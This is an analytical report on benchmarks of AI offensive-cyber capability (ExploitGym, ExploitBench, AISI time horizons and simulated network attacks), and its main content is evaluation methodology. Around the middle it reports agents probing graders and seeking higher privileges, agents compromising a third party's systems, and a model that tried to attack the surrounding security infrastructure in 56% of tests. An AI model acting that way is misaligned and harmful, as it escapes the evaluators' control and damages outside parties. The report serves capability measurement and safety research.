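| Model | Flags | Successes | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Successes with defences on |
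|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is too large to be due to chance. The two models solved 91 tasks in common. Of the 95 tasks that only one of them solved, Mythos Preview solved 66 and GPT-5.5 solved 29.

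The conditions for the two differed slightly, however. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself, and Wang and colleagues mention that the model had an extra instruction file. But Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe the prompts as identical.

Claude Opus 4.7 had 7 successes, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. It often classified a flaw as unexploitable and stopped, after 14 minutes on average, compared with 67 minutes for Opus 4.6. Its score therefore reflects early stopping as well as a lack of skill. Refusals also lowered some scores. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

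The models achieved these results with the companies' safety filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's usual filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

### How many of the 898 flaws can be exploited

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, about 17% of the full set. But Wang and colleagues did not restrict the set to flaws known to be exploitable. They do not have a working exploit for every task, so they cannot count how many tasks can be solved.

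In private correspondence with Epoch AI, they estimated that 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited with the defences off. At 65%, about 584 tasks are possible, and Mythos Preview solved 27% of them. That share would be 29% if 60% of the flaws are exploitable, and 25% if 70% are.

Agents solved 239 different tasks across all the May runs, including some that lasted up to six hours per task, so at least that many tasks are possible. The estimate was much higher and therefore relied on the researchers' judgement for more than half of the tasks it counted as possible.

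### What the defences change

The defences in ExploitGym include the V8 sandbox and the placement of programs at unpredictable positions in memory. With these defences on, Mythos Preview repeated 45 of its 157 successes, and GPT-5.5 repeated 21 of its 120. The four weakest models repeated none.

These figures probably overstate the protection somewhat. Wang and colleagues reran only the tasks that a model had solved in its single original attempt. Some of those successes were lucky, so a few would have been lost in a rerun even without the defences. The models might also have solved a few of the tasks they had originally failed, had those been rerun with the defences on.

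The V8 results help explain why GPT-5.5 looks much closer to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym than on ExploitBench. With defences off, GPT-5.5 exploited 27 of ExploitGym's V8 flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 38. With defences on, the numbers fell to 3 and 17. ExploitBench always keeps the defences on, and its main condition gave a similar result, with 0 for GPT-5.5 and 18 for Mythos Preview. Much of Mythos Preview's advantage on V8 therefore came from getting past the defences.

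On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 had more successes than Mythos Preview both without defences (22 to 12) and with them (8 to 3). These counts are small, but they suggest that the V8 result may not hold for other software.

### 300 turns or two hours

Lee and Brumley limit the number of turns rather than time or cost, because those depend on things other than skill. An attempt takes longer when the provider's servers are slow, and prices differ greatly between companies. In their runs, models that reached the same tier needed similar numbers of turns, within about a factor of two, but their times varied more than tenfold.

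Under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models took about eight times as many steps as others. Slow servers explain only part of this difference, since the fastest model took only about 2.6 times as many steps per minute as the slowest. Opus 4.7 took the fewest steps, 54 per task, mainly because it gave up early.

A turn limit disadvantages models that work in many small steps. GPT-5.5 averaged 375 steps per task on ExploitGym, more than ExploitBench's 300-turn limit would have allowed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 5.5% on a newer set of V8 flaws under the 300-turn limit and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

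ExploitGym's two-hour limit understated the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks well past the second hour, while Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes.

### Automatic checks or a judge

Retrieving the flag proves that the agent broke in, but not that it used the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved 69 of its 226 flags through a different flaw, and GPT-5.5 did so for 90 of its 210. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it decided that the assigned flaw was not exploitable and searched for another.

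If exploiting any flaw counted as success, as in CVE-Bench, the two models would score nearly the same. Wang and colleagues use the stricter count so that every agent is tested on the same task, and because agents may already know about other flaws in old software. The estimate that 60–70% of tasks are possible applies only to the strict count, because an agent can sometimes retrieve a flag through another flaw even when the assigned one can't be used to get it.

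Human experts reviewed 58 attempts to check the model-based judges. The judge based on GPT-5.5 matched their verdicts every time. The one based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56 and wrongly passed two exploits that had used a different flaw. For most models, both judges scored each success and people settled the disagreements, but only the Claude-based judge scored the successes of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If its error rate was the same for those, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not have counted, which would barely change the result.

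ExploitBench avoids such errors because its checks are deterministic. But Lee and Brumley had to design them specifically for V8, and another program would need its own. Writing such checks for the 161 projects behind ExploitGym's ordinary programs would take far more work than using a judge. A check that the agent has gained control also does not, by itself, show which flaw the agent used.

Agents in both tests sometimes tried to get around the task. Lee and Brumley examined 615 attempts on ExploitBench and found 21 serious cases. In most of these, the agent probed the grader or sought higher privileges. None of the 21 earned credit.

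OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a far more serious case, in which agents running ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. The company calls this the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Impossible tasks increase the risk of this behaviour because the agent has no legitimate way to succeed.

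### Scores since May

On 1 September 2026, less than four months after ExploitBench was released, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it. The table shows the results OpenAI published when it launched the model later that month.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 30.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 28.4% |
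| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

OpenAI was concerned that contamination might have affected the perfect score, since the vulnerabilities and their patches are public. Lee and Brumley, who had considered the same risk in May, saw agents use general techniques rather than copy published exploits, and their checks reject many copied solutions. But a model that remembers how a published exploit works could still adapt it.

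OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. The fall from 100% does not measure contamination, because the new test differs in other ways. It measures full code execution, some of its targets are complete Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not be exploitable. The result shows that Astra can exploit recent flaws. During the test, it found and used two that nobody had reported.

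Anthropic had taken similar precautions with SCONE-Bench in May, using 12 thefts reported after its models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts when given eight attempts at each.

Scores on ExploitGym can still rise. An estimated 60–70% of its flaws can be exploited, so a perfect model would score about 18 to 28 points more than Astra's 42.4%. At 65%, Astra's score is about two thirds of the achievable maximum. The true maximum could be higher, since Astra solved some of the tasks that OpenAI had chosen as the hardest or impossible.

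The newer scores are not directly comparable with those from May. GPT-5.5's 120 successes in May were 13.4% of the set, but OpenAI reported 25.95% for the same model in June, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. A different setup may have almost doubled its score. OpenAI's June figure for GPT-5.5-Cyber was 39.5%, about three points below Astra's in September.

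Running ExploitGym with the defences on would leave more room for scores to rise, since Mythos Preview's 45 successes in May were only 5% of the set. But the 60–70% estimate applies only with the defences off. Some of those flaws may be impossible to exploit with the defences on, so the highest achievable score in this more realistic setting is unknown.

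## AISI's timed tasks: difficulty in human hours

Britain's AISI gives each task in its private cyber suite a length in human working time, so it can convert a model's score into an amount of skilled work. ExploitBench scores can't be converted this way because nobody timed humans on its flaws. AISI uses the task lengths to estimate an 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this horizon had been doubling every few months and that the newest models were at the limit of what the suite could measure.

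### From solving times to a time horizon

METR developed the method for software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes four steps:

1. Give each task a human time. METR usually pays skilled people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. Run the model on every task. METR makes six attempts at each.
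3. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length.
4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which we can write as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. P reaches 80% where (t/h)^β equals one quarter. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. A smaller β widens the gap, so a 50% horizon from one evaluator is not comparable with an 80% horizon from another.

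The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works on it. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a reverse-engineering task that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours.

A horizon is also an average over tasks that can differ a lot. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

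### AISI's 95 tasks

AISI's suite has 95 tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Like Cybench's, they are capture-the-flag tasks, covering skills such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. AISI built the advanced ones with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

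AISI sorts the tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI needs task difficulty in hours rather than levels to calculate the time horizon. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. If the calculation covers all 95 tasks, it timed experts on at least 32.

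Each task is self-contained, and AISI limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per task. In AISI's published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would, within that limit, succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in the suite.

### From doubling times to yearly growth

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

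If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is about 2.8 if the horizon doubles every 8 months and about 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. Over two years, the factors would be 8 and about 34, respectively.

AISI checked whether the February estimate depended on any single model by recalculating it with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to yearly growth by a factor of 7.6 to 5.3. This is good evidence that no single model produced the trend, but the trend could still break with the next model.

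Such a break may have come with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did much better than either trend predicted. If the horizon had kept doubling every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in late September 2025, it would have reached about 40 minutes in early April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This estimate is rough and may be low, because the trend line need not pass exactly through Sonnet 4.5's result. But Mythos Preview solved every task in the suite that takes experts eight hours or more. AISI's results include a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one it first tested in April.

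AISI does not conclude that progress has permanently accelerated. Two models could be an isolated jump, or the start of a faster trend.

### Only six tasks of eight hours or more

The suite has only six tasks that take experts at least eight hours, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

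The evaluators need tasks long enough that the model starts to fail in order to estimate a horizon. If it succeeds on everything, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 200 hours fit the results almost equally well. AISI estimates its uncertainty by resampling the tasks and attempts 1,000 times, and the upper bounds for these two models are very high. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

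The lower end is uncertain too, because six tasks are a small sample. A model that could reliably solve 80% of the eight-to-twelve-hour tasks AISI might have written would have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of solving all six that AISI chose. A perfect result on those six therefore doesn't prove that the 80% horizon is above eight hours, though the model's results on shorter tasks are further evidence of where it lies.

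METR had the same problem with a larger suite. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR then estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite was nearly saturated and that METR had often guessed the human times for its longest tasks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

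### What the token limit does

AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens, which lets it compare new models with old ones. The limit also makes models fail often enough for AISI to estimate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit and its simple scaffold both understate what the models can do.

The budget is small compared with what AISI allows elsewhere. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 50 million tokens on practitioner and expert tasks and up to 100 million on simulated networks, where scores were still rising at that limit.

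AISI reports that recent models benefit most from larger token budgets. The token limit therefore lowers their horizons more than those of older models, and the trend would probably be steeper with larger budgets. Under the limit, a model can also gain a longer horizon by solving the same tasks with fewer tokens, even if it can't solve any new ones.

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, tested a larger token budget in its own study of cyber tasks. According to AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran the tasks the model had failed with 10 million tokens. Some of that gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens, since Lyptus reran only the failures. A fairer comparison would also rerun the successes and count any that became failures.

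### Lyptus Research's cyber horizons

Sean Peters published a first estimate of cyber time horizons in June 2025. He applied METR's method to five benchmarks and found a doubling time of about 5 months (Peters, 2025, *Extending cyber task horizons*). The best models then had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. Each model had only one attempt per task, which he lists as a limitation.

Peters's work led to the founding of Lyptus, which repeated the study with ten professional security practitioners. In its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus offered to pay participants and match tasks to their skills. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the time horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex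 succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours.

Three hours is 30 times Peters's figure of 6 minutes from less than a year earlier. At a doubling time of 5 to 6 months, the horizon should have only about tripled between June 2025 and February 2026. Unless the models improved far faster than either study estimated, most of the difference must come from changes in the tasks, the human times and the test setup. The two studies' doubling times, 5 and 5.7 months, are much closer than their horizons.

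The horizon also depends on the task suite. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's mainly software tasks, four times Lyptus's figure for the same model. Cyber tasks may be harder for models than software tasks of the same length, but the token limit and the choice of human experts may explain some of the difference.

### METR's software horizons

Software work overlaps with cyber work, and some of METR's tasks are on cybersecurity. Using METR's results, AISI calculated that 80% time horizons on software have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This is close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months.

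METR has since added longer and harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, and 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The longest horizons come from tasks whose answers a program can check, and models did worse on some tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

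AISI's tasks also have checkable answers, so its time horizons are weak evidence about the parts of security work where success is harder to define, such as deciding which system to examine.

### BRIDGE: inferring human times from model results

Timing people is expensive, so Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, try to infer human times from how models perform. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The chance that a model solves a task is

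P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Liu and colleagues estimate all three from a table of successes and failures. This gives difficulty on an arbitrary scale, so they use METR's human times to convert it into minutes. On METR's tasks, difficulty rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty means about 2.26 times as much human time.

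Liu and colleagues then predicted human times for other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions rose with the developers' time estimates. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the first solve time.

The Cybench result gives little reason to trust BRIDGE's predictions for long cyber tasks, which are the ones that AISI most needs to time. Liu and colleagues left out every task that no model had solved, because they could not estimate its difficulty reliably. On the remaining tasks, nearly all predictions were within a factor of two of the actual times, but the two were only moderately correlated (R² = 0.45), probably because the actual times didn't vary much.

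BRIDGE also estimates that 50% horizons double about every 6 months. This is only partly independent support for METR's trend, because BRIDGE uses METR's human times to convert difficulty to minutes. Liu and colleagues describe the support as independent.

| Estimate | Main kind of task | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
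| Lyptus, models since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's data, as analysed by AISI | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Software | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| BRIDGE | Mixed | 6 months | 4 times |

All the estimates imply that the horizon at least doubles every year. They cover different periods and levels of reliability, so their order in the table doesn't show that software horizons grow faster than cyber horizons.

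### How much errors in the human times matter

AISI has only a few human times for its six longest tasks, and other experts might have been faster or slower. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that METR's horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ. An error of that size would put Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon anywhere from 7 to 37 minutes.

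The doubling time is much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If every human time is too low by half, so is every model's horizon, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

This no longer holds if the errors depend on task length. For example, an evaluator may give the hardest tasks to the strongest experts, who finish them faster than a typical professional. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the trend would understate progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias in METR's data. AISI's estimates could have a similar problem in either direction, since its longest tasks have the fewest human completion times.

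METR averages only the successful times, which leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its participants are new to the task, while a professional often already knows the system.

### Tasks that are hard for people but easy for models

More fundamentally, human time may be a poor measure of how difficult a task is for models. AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard.

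GPT-5.5 solved all six of the longest tasks once it had enough tokens, but its average success rate on AISI's expert-level tasks was only 71.4%, according to Digital Watch. If the time estimates cover all of the expert-level tasks, the ones it failed take people less than eight hours. For a model like this, a longer task is not necessarily harder, so a time horizon becomes less useful as a measure of its ability.

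The relationship between human time and difficulty for models also seems uneven for shorter tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was almost flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

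If the same is true of AISI's tasks, some of the rapid growth up to early 2026 may come from this easy stretch, since Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes is in the middle of it. The easy stretch would not explain how Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved tasks of eight hours or more.

BRIDGE can't settle this objection, because it assumes that the tasks models fail are the ones that take people longest. If a task takes a person five minutes but only the best models can solve it, BRIDGE will predict a long human time for it.

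Real work may also be harder for models than a benchmark task of the same length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's data on work inside the company. His extrapolated 80% horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That puts OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes. The comparison is not about cybersecurity, and METR did not measure the 26.7-hour horizon. But the gap is a good reason not to assume that a model with a horizon of several hours can do several hours of a security professional's ordinary work.

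### No new horizon since May

AISI does not seem to have published a new cyber time horizon since May 2026. New timed tasks would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

In May, AISI was planning harder tests with active defences. Its December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), covers an attack on a simulated network rather than a set of timed tasks. AISI had left such networks out of its horizon estimates because it had only two.

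## The Last Ones and Cooling Tower: attacks on simulated networks

Each of AISI's timed tasks tests one skill on a self-contained target. An intruder in a company network has to use many skills in sequence, across many machines, and often can't tell in advance which machines will matter. AISI built two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, to test whether models can do this. In February 2026 the best model got about halfway through The Last Ones on average. By May a model had completed both ranges.

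### What a network adds to a single task

Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains why the institute wanted more than capture-the-flag tasks. Those tasks usually run on a handful of Linux machines that can all reach one another, so an agent can map the whole target quickly. They seldom contain false leads, and they leave out most of the slow searching that a real intrusion involves, because contestants would find it boring. Ghanem thinks the important differences between models and people probably lie in this boring work.

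In a range, firewalls divide the network, and the agent has to take over some machines before it can reach others. A document on one machine may describe a distant part of the network, so an agent that overlooks it can get stuck hours later. Ghanem thinks such connected clues are very hard to produce with software that assembles networks from standard parts, which is how most of MHBench's networks were made.

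AISI therefore designed its ranges as a whole and runs them as complete virtual machines, so it can include systems other than Linux. The security company SpecterOps helped design and build them, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. Ghanem suspects that good ranges are scarce because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

### Steps and milestones

AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes The Last Ones as a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment.

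The Last Ones is a simulated network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. According to The Decoder, the agent starts inside the network without any passwords and has to reach a protected database. To get there, it has to explore the network, obtain passwords and move from machine to machine. The designers arranged the security flaws in a chain that leads to the database, but the agent isn't told the route.

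The main score is the number of steps completed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a proportion of the 32 steps, so 16 steps count as 50%. AISI's charts also mark nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. These milestones mark points on the same scale and are not a second score. McFadyen and colleagues, however, call all 32 steps "milestones".

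The agent doesn't see its step count. In the runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, it learned only whether it had achieved the final objective. An attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than fit in the model's context window, so the model periodically replaces older parts of the record with a summary. If it leaves out a password, it may have to find that password again.

### 14 hours or 20

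AISI has published two estimates of how long The Last Ones would take a human expert: 14 hours in the paper and about 20 in its posts since April 2026. AISI does not seem to have explained the change. Its experts may have revised their estimate, or AISI may have altered the range.

The change doesn't affect the step counts, but it alters how the range compares with AISI's other tests. The longest of the timed tasks takes 12 hours, so The Last Ones would be only slightly longer at 14 hours but much longer at 20.

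The later steps also take longer on average, so the share of steps a model completes overstates the share of the work it has done. According to the paper, the first model to complete 22 of the 32 steps (69%) had done about 6 of the 14 hours of work (43%). An expert would therefore need an average of about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes for each of the last ten.

### From two steps to a full takeover

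The paper covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI then tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and in May it reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
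| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | | 6 of 10 |

The rise from 1.7 to 9.8 steps is the clearest evidence of progress from model to model, because the token budget stayed the same. AISI found that each generation of models did better than the one before at a fixed budget.

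The first version of Mythos Preview averaged six steps more than Opus 4.6, but its attempts varied widely. If the three completed attempts scored 32 and the overall average was 22, the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6. The completed attempts account for about four fifths of the difference between the two models. Few, if any, attempts were therefore close to the average of 22, so it helps to report the full completions as well.

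The rate of full completions is very sensitive to small changes in per-step reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to complete the attack 30% of the time, and 98.4% of the time to complete it 60% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, which weakens the effect, but a modest improvement in a model can still double its number of full completions.

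Ten attempts are also too few to separate the models at the top of the table. If two models had the same true success rate, a gap as large as three completions against six would arise by chance more than a third of the time. According to The Decoder, AISI first reported 2 completions for GPT-5.5, but the later figure of 3 makes no practical difference. The newer Mythos Preview's completion of Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence that it is stronger. Some published comparisons with GPT-5.5 used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI names this as one cause of disagreement about the two models.

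### Progress grows with the logarithm of tokens

AISI's paper reports that steps completed rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the tokens spent. We can write this as

S = a + b log₁₀ T

where S is the average number of steps, T is the number of tokens, a sets the starting level and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens to 16 at 100 million, so its b is about 6. Each doubling of the budget adds nearly two steps.

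AISI found gains of up to 59% when agents used 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, which matches Opus 4.6's rise from 9.8 to 15.6. The operator needs no technical skill to get this improvement and only has to let the agent run longer.

Each further step takes more tokens than the last. Going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds about two steps, and so does going from 50 to 100 million. If this trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need nearly 40 billion tokens to average all 32 steps. At AISI's figure of $85 for an attempt of 100 million tokens, that would cost over $30,000. This estimate is a guess far beyond the budgets AISI tested, and it may be too low because the last steps take people longest. It became irrelevant within two months, when a better model, Mythos Preview, completed the attack with 100 million tokens.

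AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on single tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Older models had gained much less because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so a small budget mattered little when testing them. AISI dates the change to models released around November 2025.

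### When a failure means too small a budget

No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions, even for Mythos Preview, and might have concluded that current models could not complete the attack.

A fixed token limit hurts performance most on the longest tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, and that an hour of human work takes an agent millions of tokens. At 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work, a 20-hour attack would take 30 million tokens, the level at which the first completions appeared.

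The token budget also changes the time horizons that AISI calculates from its single tasks. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Among models released over the past year, the growth trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

However, more tokens help only up to a point. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for every release period it examined. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because this point rose over time and may be above 100 million tokens for recent models on The Last Ones. Subject matter also makes a difference. On a test of medical questions, every model that AISI tried levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that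 extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by trying a password and seeing whether it works.

Before calling a task out of reach, an evaluator should therefore at least show that the score has stopped rising as the budget grows. But McFadyen and colleagues point out that a time limit or poor handling of the model's memory can make a score level off even when the model could go further.

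### What a takeover costs

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI hasn't published this figure for The Last Ones, but we can estimate it. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, which would make a full attempt about $425. Each takeover would then cost around $1,400 if 3 in 10 attempts succeed, or around $700 if 6 in 10 do. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because a successful attempt can end before it uses all its tokens. Even at $1,400, a takeover would cost the same as 20 hours of expert work at $70 an hour.

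Cheaper models do not get as far. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests two models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. An attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

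Someone could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt, but this helps only if the attempts fail at different places rather than all stopping at the same obstacle. AISI also cautions that a stall alone isn't enough to tell whether the model lacks the security skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can autonomously break into a weakly defended company network. The open model Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in the joint British and American assessment, but that average isn't enough to tell whether the conclusion is right, because it could include some full takeovers or none.

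The leading US models averaged 28.5 of 32 steps in that assessment, which leaves little room for improvement on The Last Ones. They reached this score less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out and about three months after a model first completed all the steps. The remaining differences are mostly in how reliably and cheaply a model finishes.

### Why failing on Cooling Tower was weak evidence

Cooling Tower looked much harder at first. The most recent models in AISI's paper completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its 7 steps, and no attempt got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete it.

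Cooling Tower begins with ordinary office computers, and AISI reports that Mythos Preview "got stuck on IT sections of this range". It never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure doesn't show how good it is at attacking industrial systems.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, give a method for detecting this problem. They mark the earliest point in a task where the agent can use the ability being tested, and call reaching it "exposure". They then report how many attempts reach that point and how many of those succeed.

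In one of the researchers' tasks, an agent has to find a piece of information, do some other work and then use the information. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed, and in many of those attempts it had never found the information, although the failures looked like a memory problem. A hint that helped only with the search raised the share of attempts that found the information to 95.4%, compared with 65.5% for an equally long but useless message, so the interruption itself does not explain the gain. The same hint made the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash do worse, so a diagnosis for one model may not apply to its successor.

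For Cooling Tower, the corresponding figures would be the share of attempts that get through the office network and the share of those that succeed against the industrial equipment. AISI could also start some attempts with the agent already past the office network.

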